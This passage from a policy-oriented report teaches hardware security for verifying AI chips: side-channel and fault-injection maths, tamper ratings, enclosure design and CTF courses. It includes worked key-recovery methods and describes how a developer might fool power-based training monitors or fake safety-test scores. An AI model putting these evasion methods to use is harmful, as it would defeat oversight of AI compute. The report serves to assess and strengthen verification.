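A short calculation gives a rough value for *c*. When the correlation is small, an estimate of it from *n* traces has a typical error of about 1/√*n*. The attacker compares two estimates, one for the right key and one for a wrong key whose true correlation is zero, so the typical error in the difference is √(2/*n*). To be 99.99% sure that the right key comes out ahead, the attacker needs ρ to be about 3.72 times this error:

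ρ = 3.72 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 3.72² / ρ² ≈ 28/ρ².

The constant 28 is only a guide. With 255 wrong values, there is still up to a 2.6% chance that at least one scores higher than the correct one. Wrong keys also don't always have a correlation of zero, as *One for All, All for One* points out in its review of earlier estimates. The square matters more than the constant, because a correlation ten times weaker requires a hundred times as many traces.

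| Correlation (ρ) | Traces needed | Time at 100 traces a second | Time at one trace a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 28 seconds | 2 days |
| 0.01 | 280,000 | 47 minutes | 6 months |
| 0.001 | 28 million | 3 days | 53 years |

Noise protects the key only by making an attack take more time and money. At a correlation of 0.01, it may well stop a thief who has the chip for ten minutes, but it will not stop an owner who has it for a year and can request 100 new signatures a second.

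The last column suggests that limiting how often a chip uses its key can protect the key better than adding noise. Nagpal (2024) describes a stricter limit, in which the device replaces its key after only two encryptions, so the attacker never collects enough traces for any one key. This is harder with an attestation key, because the inspector has to know which public key to trust. The chip could use a long-term key to sign a series of short-lived ones, but it would still use the long-term key each time it signed a new one.

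Adding noise is also expensive. In Standaert's example, an attacker needs 10 traces to break an AES circuit that handles 8 bits at a time, 40 for a 32-bit circuit and 160 for a 128-bit one, because the extra bits act as noise. But the 32-bit circuit costs four times as much as the 8-bit one, and an attacker can cancel some of the noise by guessing more of the key at once. Standaert concludes that noise helps but isn't enough by itself.

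A more efficient defence is *masking*, which splits each secret value into several random shares that reveal it only when combined. The number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the overhead grows only with the square of the number of shares. But this works only if each share leaks independently and with enough noise, and Standaert warns that masking is hard to implement securely.

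Some attacks don't follow the 28/ρ² rule. In a *profiled* attack, the attacker first studies a similar device while controlling its inputs and key, and learns what each secret value looks like in a trace. The attacker may then need only one trace from the real target. An AI developer that owns thousands of identical chips has many to practise on if it can load its own keys into some of them.

Attestation reports may be particularly exposed because they carry signatures. In the Digital Signature Algorithm, anyone who learns the random number *k* used to make one signature can calculate the private key. If a single trace reveals that number, a limit of one report a minute doesn't protect the key. A vendor that quotes a number of traces should therefore state which attack the number covers.

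*Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) tests a defence for a different secret, the weights of a neural network. The experiment used up to 5,000 traces from an unprotected version and 50,000 from one that calculates in a random order. Even with 50,000 traces, the attack couldn't distinguish the right weights from wrong ones. By the rule above, this suggests a correlation of less than about 0.024 for that attack. The result doesn't rule out success with a million traces, or with a better attack on the same 50,000.

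Kocher (2015) points out in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis* that testers can prove a device insecure, but evidence that it is secure is always more open-ended. If nobody recovers the key in 50,000 traces, that is a useful finding, but it is not enough to conclude that the chip resists power analysis.

### A cache attack that works without the cache

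MIT's *Website Fingerprinting Lab* (2026) is the easiest of the labs to run at home, and probably the most useful for someone who assesses verification proposals. A student writes a web page that works out which website is loading in another window on the same computer. The page can't see the other window, so it must use a side channel.

The student first measures how many memory reads it takes before the browser's clock advances, because the clock is so coarse that a single read appears to take no time. Since the attacking page can't time single reads, it sets up a block of data as large as the processor's biggest cache and counts how many times it can read through the whole block in a few milliseconds. The count should fall if another website is using the cache heavily. The page repeats this for five seconds, and the list of counts is the trace.

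The student then runs a script that opens four websites 20 times each, which takes about seven minutes. A standard machine-learning program trains on 16 traces from each site and predicts which site produced each of the remaining traces. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and most students easily reach 80%. Almost anyone would conclude from this result that the information leaks through the cache.

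Next, the student deletes every memory read from the attack, so the page only adds one to a counter as fast as it can. The page is no longer designed to measure the cache, but it can still identify the websites. The student has to compare the two accuracies, decide whether the original was really a cache attack, and guess what else might explain the results. The staff warn that students can't verify their guess without a detailed investigation, and they give full credit for any logical guess.

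With only 16 test traces, each accounts for about six percentage points of accuracy, so a drop from 94% to 88% is one additional error. The lab can therefore show that the attack still works without memory reads, but not whether it has become slightly better or worse.

### Testing the explanation

The lab is based on work that Jack Cook began as an undergraduate in the first year of the MIT course. Cook had almost no hardware experience and was trying to reproduce a published cache attack. With 100 websites to choose from in Chrome on Linux, the counting version identified the correct one 96.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the published attack.

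Cook, Drean and colleagues (2022), in *There's Always a Bigger Fish*, attribute both attacks mainly to *system interrupts*, in which the processor pauses whatever it is running to respond to a network card or other device. Loading a website causes many of these pauses, and a page can't count while it is paused. They recorded every pause in the counting program and found that interrupts caused more than 99% of those longer than 100 nanoseconds.

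They also tested defences. Cook's blog post reports that deliberately disturbing the cache reduced the cache attack's accuracy only from 78.4% to 76.2%, while generating extra interrupts reduced it to 55.3%. The two disturbances may not have been equally strong, but a defence based on the cache explanation would have worked poorly.

However, the interrupt explanation is now in dispute. Feng, O'Connel and colleagues, in *Fish and Chips*, studied the counting attack on a machine where they could close four possible channels. With all four closed, its accuracy fell to 3.1%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. They then opened one channel at a time. Cook's team had done the reverse, starting at 95.2% and removing possible causes one after another:

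| Possible cause | Accuracy after Cook's team had removed this and the causes above it | Accuracy when Feng and colleagues left only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in processor speed | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| Competition for the same core | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Interrupts | 88.2% (only those that Linux can move to another core) | 95.3% |
| Cache | Not in this series | 95.2% |

Cook's team saw accuracy fall by one point when they fixed the processor's speed, and concluded that changes in speed didn't explain the attack. But if each of four channels carries enough information on its own, the attack can still succeed when one is closed, so the small drop doesn't prove that the attack never used changes in speed.

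The cache can affect even a program that only counts. On some processors, a busy website pushes the program's instructions out of the cache, and the program has to wait while the processor fetches them again.

Feng and colleagues also measured which events rose and fell with the counts. For the cache attack it was cache misses, as its inventors had said. For the counting attack it was usually changes in processor speed. This ranking is less certain than the results of the one-at-a-time experiments, because correlated events needn't cause each other. Their version of the cache attack was also a C program that read memory differently from the original web page. There is good evidence that several channels are each sufficient, but it doesn't settle which one matters most in an ordinary browser. A student who reads only the 2022 paper may therefore learn the wrong cause along with a good habit.

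An inspector could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company offers a monitor that recognises AI training from a building's power use and was right 95% of the time in tests. Its machine-learning model may have learned the rhythm in which chips exchange data during training, or it may have learned that the training runs in the test happened to last longer than the other jobs. A developer could disguise the difference in length with almost no effort by splitting its training runs into shorter ones.

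A side-channel monitor may work well with an honest developer even if nobody knows why. To judge whether it would catch a dishonest one, the inspector needs to know what that developer would have to change to avoid detection. A researcher can ask how accurate the monitor is without the supposed signal, how accurate it is with only that signal, and whether anybody has tried to fool it.

### What students achieve, and what is harder alone

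The main evidence on how students do is a spring 2022 trial in which Mengjia Yan, who leads the MIT course, and her students tested the first five labs on 16 undergraduates and master's students. Yan reports in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers, that almost everyone completed all five with some help from a teaching assistant. So the labs are feasible for MIT students who can ask staff for help. But Yan doesn't report how much help they needed, whether they could analyse an unfamiliar system afterwards, or whether they learned more than they would have from reading. The 2026 exam could provide better evidence, but no results seem to be public.

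Yan also reports that 26 teams entered a small side-channel competition at a 2022 conference tutorial, and three captured all the flags. The tasks, participants and time available differed from those in the labs, so this is weak evidence about the labs themselves, but it does suggest that finishing such exercises in a short time is unusual.

Someone studying alone has the handouts and starter code but not the solutions, which Yan withholds because the course reuses the labs. The lack of suitable machines may be a bigger problem, because the labs have to run directly on the hardware rather than in a virtual machine, which rules out most ordinary cloud servers. For Rowhammer, MIT's staff looked for computers with vulnerable memory and told students where the weak rows were. If the attack fails on a home computer, the learner can't tell whether the code is wrong or the memory isn't vulnerable.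 Attackers face the same uncertainty, but a beginner could lose weeks to it.

A reader who doesn't know C will have to skip most of the labs. The website-fingerprinting lab requires only Python and a little JavaScript, which the handout introduces, and it uses machine learning as a ready-made tool. The Texas reading list on TEEs requires no programming, though the papers are hard to follow without some knowledge of computer architecture.

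Power analysis is also easy to simulate in Python. The learner picks a secret key byte, generates random message bytes, looks up each *S*(*p* ⊕ *k*), counts the ones and adds random noise. For random bytes, the number of ones has a variance of 2. With noise of standard deviation σ, the correlation is therefore

ρ = √(2 / (2 + σ²)).

Setting the noise level σ to 14 gives a correlation of about 0.1, and setting it to 141 gives about 0.01. At σ = 14, the attack should nearly always identify the right key with 2,800 traces and usually fail with 280. The learner can then raise the noise and see how many more traces the attack needs, or try a wrong prediction of the power use and see how much less effective the attack becomes.

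A researcher can use the simulation to learn what a trace count means and to check a vendor's arithmetic. It doesn't show how long it takes to connect a probe to a real chip or find the right moment in a trace, so the researcher still has to ask a specialist what correlation an attacker could realistically get.

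## What do fault-injection and hardware exercises teach, and does it carry over to data-centre chips?

Fault injection makes a chip compute something wrong, whereas power analysis only measures it. Trying fault injection in a lab gives learners some feel for how much searching and luck a physical attack takes. But the labs use small, cheap chips, which differ from AI accelerators (chips for training and running AI models) in almost every way that affects an attacker.

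### How a brief disturbance gets past a check

A chip's clock ticks millions or billions of times a second. Between two ticks, signals pass through a chain of switches, and at the second tick the chip stores whatever value has reached the end. The weakness, as the University of New South Wales (UNSW) explains in *Fault Injection Attacks and SoC Security* (2026), is that a circuit needs enough power and enough time to settle on the right value. Suppose the signals normally take 15 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 20. A brief drop in the supply voltage slows the switches, and if the signals now take 22 nanoseconds, the chip stores an unfinished value. An extra clock tick after 10 nanoseconds has the same effect with no change in voltage.

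Most errors of this kind are useless to an attacker. But a device with secure boot checks the signature on its software and stops if the signature is invalid. If the disturbance corrupts that check, or the instruction that would stop the device, the device may carry on as if the signature were valid.

It is hard to disturb the chip at the right moment and with the right strength. A disturbance that is too weak changes nothing, and one that is too strong crashes the chip. The right moment may last a single clock cycle, and the attacker usually doesn't know which one, so they restart the device repeatedly and try different settings. If there are 1,000 possible moments and 10 possible strengths, and only one combination works, an attacker who picks combinations at random succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average. At ten tries a second, the average wait is about 17 minutes.

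The designer could make each try less likely to succeed, for instance by adding random delays before the check. If that cuts the success rate by a factor of ten, the average wait rises to nearly three hours, which would hardly bother an attacker who owns the device. It works much better to change what happens after a failure. If the device notices every failed try and erases its keys after the third, the attacker's chance of success is

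1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.03%.

Each try is as likely to work as the one before. The response to failure can therefore matter more than the failure rate, so a vendor that quotes only the failure rate may omit the more important information.

### When three failures are not enough protection

The figure of 0.03% assumes that the device notices every failure. If it notices only a fraction *d* of them, and each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of success before the third detection is roughly

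1 − (*d* / (*d* + *p*))<sup>3</sup>.

If *p* is one in 10,000, the attacker has a 3% chance of success when the device detects one failure in a hundred, and a 25% chance when it detects one in a thousand. The designer also has to store the failure count where the attacker can't reset it by cutting the power.

A more serious problem is that the attacker may be able to practise elsewhere. The 10,000 tries are spent finding the right settings, and somebody who already knows them may need only one try. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, addresses this in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), its rules for rating attacks on smartcards. Testers face a very large number of possible settings, and they can use up a great many cards if the cards disable themselves. ENISA therefore sometimes lets them use "open samples", cards on which they can run their own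 programs and bypass some protections. Once they find the weak spot on an open sample, they have far fewer settings to try on the real card.

An AI developer might do the same with an engineering sample, or with an older model that has the same circuit but doesn't erase its keys. A researcher who hears that a chip erases its keys should ask whether anybody can get a similar chip that doesn't.

The odds also depend on how many chips the attacker can sacrifice. At a 0.03% success rate per chip, an attacker with 10,000 chips has a 95% chance of at least one success. On average, each success would use up about 3,300 chips, worth $100 million at $30,000 each, and inspectors would probably notice so many dead chips. A state might still pay that much for a key that every chip shares, but probably not for a key that only one chip uses.

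Erasing keys also harms honest owners when the alarm is false. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare in flexHEG devices so that they don't disrupt normal work. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, even one false alarm per chip every thousand years would put about 100 chips a year out of action. A manufacturer under pressure from customers would be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, which would give an attacker more tries.

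### A book, a course and a contest

*The Hardware Hacking Handbook* (van Woudenberg and O'Flynn, 2021, 512 pages) is the most complete practical book. Chapters 4 to 6 introduce fault injection and end with a lab, and chapter 7 applies it to a real device that stores cryptocurrency. The book covers faults caused by voltage, clock signals, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, and an appendix lists lab equipment for different budgets. Someone who only wants to judge other people's claims could read the first chapter, which introduces threat modelling, the fault chapters, and the last chapter, on countermeasures and certification.

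UNSW's course COMP6420 lets students do more of the work themselves. According to UNSW's *Syllabus* (2026), five labs count for 50% of the grade, three short reports for 20% and a hardware capture-the-flag exercise for 30%. In the first report, students analyse a real hardware security incident. UNSW lends every student a training board called the Hackster, which has a programmable chip, two small processors and a circuit for measuring power use. The design, software and course materials are free online, and outsiders can build a board or order one.

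In the fault lab, students recover an AES key by comparing correct and faulty encryptions of the same message. In the last round of AES, the chip looks up a byte *x* in the substitution table *S* and combines the result with a key byte *k*. The output is *c* = *S*(*x*) ⊕ *k*. If a fault changes *x* by an amount *e* just before the lookup, the output becomes *c*′ = *S*(*x* ⊕ *e*) ⊕ *k*. The student knows *c* and *c*′ and can undo the lookup for each of the 256 possible values of *k*. The right one satisfies

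*S*<sup>−1</sup>(*c* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ *S*<sup>−1</sup>(*c*′ ⊕ *k*) = *e*.

The student doesn't know *e* either, but in this lab the same byte always has the same fault. A second message gives a second equation, so the student keeps the values of *k* for which both equations give the same *e*. On average about one wrong value also passes, and a third message usually rules it out.

In UNSW's *Fault Injection Attack* (2026), however, students hold down a button and the board produces the error for them. They learn what an attacker can do with a faulty answer, but they do none of the 17-minute search described above. A student could get full marks without learning whether real faults take minutes or months to produce.

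The analysis is still relevant to attestation, because a faulty signature can reveal a key even faster. Many devices speed up RSA by computing the signature in two halves, one for each of the secret prime numbers whose product is *n*. In the earlier example, *n* was 33, its factors were 3 and 11, and the correct signature on the message 2 was 29. If a fault spoils only the half for 3, the device might send 7 instead. Anyone who checks this signature gets 7<sup>3</sup> = 343, which differs from the message by 341. The largest number that divides both 341 and 33 is 11, so one wrong signature has revealed a secret factor, which is enough to calculate the private key. A device can prevent this by checking each signature before sending it, so a good question for an AI chip's manufacturer is whether the chip does this.

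UNSW's capture-the-flag exercise is closer to a verification problem than any of the labs. In *COMP6420's Hardware Capture The Flag (CTF)* (2026), students play rebels who have captured a data core from an enemy ship. The core has a case with six screws, a light sensor that triggers self-destruction if somebody opens the case carelessly, and two countdown timers, one in hardware and one in software. Cutting the power erases the data. Students plan their attack in advance, practise on their own boards and then have three minutes with the real core.

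One of the protections is a three-digit password on a maintenance connection. The connection's stated speed allows about 720 guesses a second. If the core answers immediately and never limits guesses, an attacker can try all 1,000 passwords in under two seconds. With a limit of three guesses, the chance of success would be 0.3%. The same arithmetic applies to fault injection, where the chance of success also depends on the number of attempts.

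Students must also write a three-page report on the weaknesses they used, how the attack would fare against a better design, and how to improve the design they attacked. Writing the report is good practice for judging flexHEG or any other enclosure. A policy researcher who can't build the attack can still do part of the exercise on paper, by listing the core's protections and working out which ones depend on others.

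The Embedded Security Challenge is a student contest within CSAW, a yearly security event that began at New York University. The challenge started in 2008, and CSAW (2025) calls it the oldest hardware security competition in the world. The 2025 contest covered side channels and fault injection on the ChipWhisperer Nano, a small training board. Teams had to try several kinds of attack and suggest defences. The University of Delaware (2025), whose staff run the challenge, encouraged them to use AI to automate attacks and design defences. Teams that qualified on 29 September had until 3 November to submit a final report, and the finals followed two days later.

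In CSAW's *Embedded Security Challenge* (2026), teams attack and secure a smart-home device built on another cheap board, and only the finalists receive hardware. Each team has up to four university students and needs a faculty adviser, so most working policy researchers can't enter. In CSAW's separate *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025), students use AI to hide malicious circuits in a chip design. This contest is useful for thinking about back doors but involves no physical attack.

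Of the three, the UNSW course is the most useful for learning to judge claims, because students have to defend a design as well as break one. The book is better for learning how real faults behave. The contest gives students a deadline and competitors, but neither edition used a chip with anything like the protections an AI treaty would need.

### How laboratories grade physical security

Professionals judge a device's tamper resistance by how much effort it takes to defeat, although manufacturers sometimes call a device "tamper-proof". In the university lecture slides *Attacking smartcards*, Poll asks whether that effort is greater than what the attacker stands to gain. Poll adds that cards made ten years ago may be easy to break today, so an assessment should also state when it was made.

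Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has a points system for rating the effort an attack takes. ENISA adapts it in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), whose annexes cover tachographs and the modules that protect banks' keys. Evaluators look for an attack and score two stages of it, which ENISA calls identification (working the attack out) and exploitation (repeating it on another device with written instructions). More difficulty earns more points, so a high total counts in the manufacturer's favour.

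Here is how evaluators might score a made-up attack that gets the signing key out of an enclosed AI server:

| Factor | Working out the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | One working week | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 2 | Trained technician | 1 |
| Knowledge | Confidential design details | 3 | In the instructions | 0 |
| Access | Two working servers | 6 | One working server | 4 |
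| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| **Total** | | **19** | | **12** |

The two scores add up to 31. If this is the easiest attack, the server counts as resistant to attackers of "moderate" potential, the grade for 25 to 34.5 points. A total of 35 or more is graded "high", and a total below 14 gets no grade.

The row for opportunity can decide the grade. It covers how long the attacker needs with the device and the risk of being detected. The owner of an AI server can work on it undisturbed, so the row scores zero. For a visitor who must spend a week beside somebody else's server, ENISA gives five points, which raises the total to 36 and the server's grade to "high". A company could honestly advertise the higher grade to customers who worry about intruders, but an inspector who worries about the company itself should use the lower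 one.

Even a "high" rating doesn't mean that a state would fail. Suppose the attacker owns the building, but the attack takes more than a month to work out and more than a month to repeat. It also needs experts from several fields, confidential design details, one working device at each stage and several kinds of custom-made equipment. This attack scores 49 points, well above the threshold, yet a large intelligence agency could probably manage it. The scale also treats six weeks and two years as the same amount of time. It was made for products such as payment terminals, where few attackers would spend two years on one device. A treaty needs finer distinctions at the top of the scale.

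The total can also hide the more important of the two scores. To cheat on a limit on computation, a developer may need to defeat thousands of chips, so the effort of repeating the attack matters most. ENISA's smartcard rules give no points for repetition if the first attack reveals a master key that every device shares. They also treat an attack as impractical if the system cancels a lost card's keys before the attacker can extract them. An AI agreement could similarly require attestation keys to be replaced often, although an owner who attacks a chip won't report it as lost.

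Evaluators also have limited time. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip from scratch to take about three person-months, far less time than a state could spend attacking one.

The other common system is FIPS 140-3, the American standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets it out, and approved laboratories test products against it. A joint American and Canadian programme then reviews the results, as NIST explains. The standard has four levels. atsec (2019), a security testing company, summarises the physical requirements:

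| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or coating, and a response when somebody opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A response to a breach anywhere in the enclosure, and protection against fault injection |

According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a guide to the standard, a level 3 device should respond by immediately erasing all unprotected secrets. At levels 3 and 4 the maker must also deal with abnormal voltages and temperatures, but only level 4 requires protection against deliberate faults. A reader therefore learns very little from "FIPS-certified" without the level. Petrie and Aarne counted only four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken any of them.

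A FIPS level shows which protections a device has, while attack points estimate how much work it takes to get past them. Neither covers whether the device stops working after a breach. A bank wants a breached device to lose its keys, which makes it harmless, but an AI chip that has lost its keys can still train a model unless its designers have also made it disable itself.

With these tools, a researcher can replace "tamper-proof" with a statement that somebody could check. For the made-up server, it might read:

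In 2026, after three months of work on this enclosure, evaluators found one way to reach the signing key. The attack took an expert more than a month and required two working servers and confidential design documents. Repeating it takes a trained technician about a week per server and reveals only that server's key. Afterwards, the server shows no sign of the attack. The evaluators did not test voltage faults.

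It is longer and sounds much less impressive than "tamper-proof", but an official could use it to decide how often to inspect. If a technician needs a week per server, they could get through about 50 servers between yearly inspections. The official could also use the sentence about voltage faults to decide which test to fund next.

### From a training board to a data-centre chip

Most of what makes an attack easy on a training board is missing from an AI accelerator:

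| | Training board | Data-centre accelerator | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process size (roughly, how small the circuits are) | Often 40 nanometres or more | About 4 nanometres | Harder to single out one circuit |
| Packaging | One small chip with exposed pins | Several large pieces of silicon in one package | Fewer places to reach a signal |
| Memory | Kilobytes, inside the chip | Many gigabytes beside the main chip, and more in the server | More data leaves the main chip |
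| Cooling | None | Up to 1,200 watts of heat to remove | The cooling must keep working during the attack |
| Firmware (built-in software) | The learner can read and change it | The manufacturer signs it and keeps much of it secret | Finding the right moment takes longer |
| Price | Tens of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars | Each ruined chip costs more |

Glitching a training board in an afternoon therefore doesn't show that a beginner could glitch an Nvidia chip in a weekend. It is equally unjustified to conclude that accelerators are too complicated to attack.

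An attacker may not need to disturb the circuits that do the AI calculations. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia accelerator reportedly also contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, which probably handle tasks such as security and managing the chip. These are more like the processors on a training board, although they sit inside a far more complex chip. The price of an accelerator also deters a thief or a student much more than a developer that already owns thousands. Needing large amounts of memory can also make a device less secure.

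Two recent studies fill part of the gap between training boards and data-centre accelerators. In *Security through Transparency*, Muench, Cullen and colleagues report on a public challenge to break the RP2350, a cheap processor with secure boot and circuits that protect against fault injection. They still managed to inject faults and extract secrets. The RP2350 is the successor to the processor on UNSW's training board, so this result is strong evidence that adding protections to a small chip isn't enough to secure it, but weak evidence about data-centre chips.

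The other used a commercial AI chip for small devices such as cameras. The ICMC conference talk *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026) describes thousands of controlled trials in which faults made the chip detect objects that weren't there or miss ones that were. The chip gave these wrong results with high confidence and kept running normally. This suggests a problem for verification besides stolen keys. An attestation report identifies the running program but doesn't show that the circuits carried it out correctly. In principle, a developer could run an approved safety test on an approved model and still get a false score. Nobody seems to have shown this on a data-centre accelerator, and rerunning the test on another machine would be a simple way to catch it.

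Attacks on TEEs provide the most direct evidence about data-centre hardware. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack on server processors, broke the guarantee that only a genuine TEE can sign an attestation report. The equipment cost under $1,000. ENISA's smartcard rules class equipment costing up to €10,000 as "standard", so it would add only three points to the attack-potential score. The attack still needed physical access and people with the right expertise, whose time isn't included in the equipment price.

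Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from their threat models. Petrie and Aarne, writing before TEE.fail, noted that Nvidia didn't claim its version of confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering, so the attack didn't break a protection that any of the three companies had promised. UNSW teaches students that data-centre products usually face a high risk of remote attack and a lower risk of physical attack. That is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, but physical attack becomes the main risk when the suspect owns the data centre.

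The trade-off between memory and security came up at the Trustless TEE meeting in San Francisco in June 2025. The agenda lists a session by Andrew Miller on Intel's decision to drop a hash tree when it moved SGX, one of its TEEs, from personal computers to servers (Flashbots, 2025). The tree let the processor detect changes to its memory, but checking it takes extra work on every access, and that work grows with the size of the memory. Someone who has built the small hash tree from the cryptography exercises can understand what Intel's tree protected and why Intel might want to do without it.

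The exercises carry over to data-centre chips by preparing the learner to ask whether the threat model includes the owner, which secrets leave the chip, and what happens after a failed attempt. They don't show how many attempts an attack on an accelerator would take.

### What enclosure designers propose

If a chip can't resist tampering by its owner, designers can put it in a tamper-resistant enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so expensive protection for them would hardly affect the rest of the industry. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding 1–2% to the cost would normally be a significant burden, and that this threshold would rise to about 5% if regulations required the protection and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. For a $30,000 chip, that gives a budget of $300 to $6,000.

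One of their options is to derive the device's secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure wall. Cutting through the wall changes those properties and destroys the key. This needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, and some attacks are faster. Also, losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something that the key unlocks, such as its firmware. If a single employee of the manufacturer leaked that firmware, every stolen or breached chip could be made usable again.

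The alternative is to monitor the mesh all the time, with a battery for when the power is off, and to add sensors for voltage, temperature, radiation and lasers. Petrie and Aarne suggest several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat them all by disabling one part. The device could ruin the chip by releasing a large electric charge into it, which might work as an addition to existing designs. Permanent switches throughout the chip would be more thorough, but the manufacturer would have to build them in from the start. Burning the chip with a reactive powder is still experimental.

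Heat makes protecting a data-centre chip from tampering much harder than protecting a bank's keys, and learners never meet this problem on a training board. An enclosure around a 1,200-watt chip has to let heat out without letting a tool in. It could be a very thin layer between the chip and its cooler, or it could let air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside.

The size of the enclosure involves another trade-off. A larger enclosure is quicker to design and easier to fit to existing servers, but an attacker who defeats it frees far more chips at once. Suppose that defeating one enclosure takes a technician 40 hours, and a developer wants to free 10,000 chips. If each chip has its own enclosure, the work takes 400,000 hours, or about 200 person-years. If each enclosure holds a rack of 72 chips, it takes about 5,600 hours, or less than three person-years.

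It is also harder to maintain. If 5% of chips fail each year, the chance that all 72 in a rack survive the year is only about 2.5%. Inspectors would have to let technicians open most of the racks, or the developer would have to install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. Petrie and Aarne prefer enclosures that stay sealed, so they suggest installing spares.

Working prototypes of some of these parts exist. At the Trustless TEE meeting, Jonathan Happel was due to demonstrate a tamper mesh and Mehmet Sencan was due to present "Blowing up chips for fun and security". The programme also had two demonstrations of attacks that use information leaked through power consumption. The defence demonstrations shared a 15-minute slot, and the agenda gives no results. Such a demonstration can show that a mesh reacts when its designer breaks it, but a determined opponent would choose a different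 method of attack.

Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they say it is difficult to estimate how much effort each additional device would take. For a treaty, that effort matters more than whether a state can open one box. Cheating on a large scale would be slow and hard to hide if each chip took a week of skilled work, but the enclosure would add little if each took ten minutes once somebody had found the method. A public challenge like the one for the RP2350 could measure this by giving outsiders working enclosures, paying them to break in, and publishing how long the second one took.

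## What does capture-the-flag practice teach, now that AI can solve most of it?

The organisers of a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest plant flaws for players to find, so the contest rarely ends with nobody succeeding, as a public challenge to break a real device could. This suits beginners, who always have something to find and know they have found it when they get the flag. But someone who judges verification claims has to deal with systems that may have no flaw, or none that anybody can find. AI agents can also now capture most flags by themselves, so a flag no longer shows that a person has learned anything.

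### Two formats and a beginner's task

*CTF for education* (2026) compares four formats, but nearly all contests use one of two of them. In a *jeopardy* contest, the organisers publish separate tasks in categories such as cryptography, websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Harder tasks earn more points, and teams usually have 24 to 48 hours.

In an *attack-defence* contest, which lasts about eight hours, every team gets an identical copy of a machine running about eight flawed services. Each team has to repair its own services without breaking them, while using the same flaws to steal flags from the other teams. The organisers add new flags every round, so teams have to automate their attacks.

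Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *To Play or Not to Play*, look back on 20 years of ENOFLAG, a team at the Technical University of Berlin that has played in over 200 contests. They say attack-defence dominated when the team began, but jeopardy has overtaken it, perhaps because jeopardy is easier to run. Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, counted 969 contests from 2012 to October 2020 on CTFtime, the main website for such events. Of these, 86% were jeopardy and 12% were attack-defence.

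Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe a jeopardy task that shows what beginners do. Somebody has tampered with a copy of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, and hidden a disguised password in it. With a made-up password, the solution goes like this:

1. The player compares the tampered program with the genuine one. The extra code contains the text "ofuehru" and combines each character of the password with the password's length, using XOR.
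2. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Doing this twice with the same number restores the original, so the player only needs to know the length.
3. XOR changes characters but doesn't add or remove any. The disguised text has seven characters, so the length is 7.
4. The computer stores "o" as 111, which is 1101111 in binary. Combining it with 7, or 0000111, gives 1101000, which is 104, the code for "h". The other letters work the same way, and the password is "harbour".

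Anyone with a copy of the program can read it and undo the disguise in minutes. Changing the password doesn't help, because the attacker can read the new one too. A secret stored in every copy of a chip's firmware has much the same weakness. A player who works this out has answered all four questions that judgment requires, but earns no more points than one who solves the challenge without working it out.

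### How pwn.college divides up hard tasks

Most tasks are much harder than this one, and a beginner who gets stuck usually learns only that the flag is wrong. The free website pwn.college, run by staff at Arizona State University, tries to solve this problem. *PWN The Learning Curve* (Nelson and Shoshitaishvili, 2024) describes about 400 challenges, each isolating one idea, that build up to complete attacks on an operating system.

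A *buffer overflow* shows how such a division can work. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a name but accepts 80. The last 16 bytes overwrite whatever comes next. A course could turn this into four tasks:

1. Find how long the name must be to crash the program.
2. Use the extra bytes to change a neighbouring value, such as the one that records whether the user is an administrator.
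3. Overwrite the address that tells the program where to continue, so that it jumps to code that prints the flag.
4. Do the same when the program loads at a different address each time.

A student who fails the third task knows that the first two skills aren't the problem. The staff add steps where many students give up or ask the same question. Some challenges also have guided versions that let students work on the idea before mastering the debugging tools.

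Students work in a browser on a ready-made Linux system. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili (2024) explain in *DOJO* that each challenge keeps its flag in a file that only the challenge program can read, so the student has to make the program reveal it. In a practice mode, students get administrator rights and can look at everything, but the flag is a dummy, so they have to repeat the attack in the normal mode to get the real one.

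*Open Cybersecurity Education* (Nelson, Wasinger et al., 2026) reviews the site's first five years open to the public. By November 2025, more than 50,000 people had solved at least one challenge, and only about 10% of them came from the university. More than 13,500 had stayed for over 90 days, including 3,833 who had stayed for over a year. However, these durations run from a person's first solved challenge to their latest, so someone who solved one challenge in 2023 and another in 2025 counts as staying for two years.

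Many students on the advanced course report spending 20 to 30 hours a week on the site, or 300 to 450 hours over a 15-week term. Those students chose the course, but Nelson and colleagues found motivation much more fragile in the compulsory introductory course, which 600 to 1,000 students take each term.

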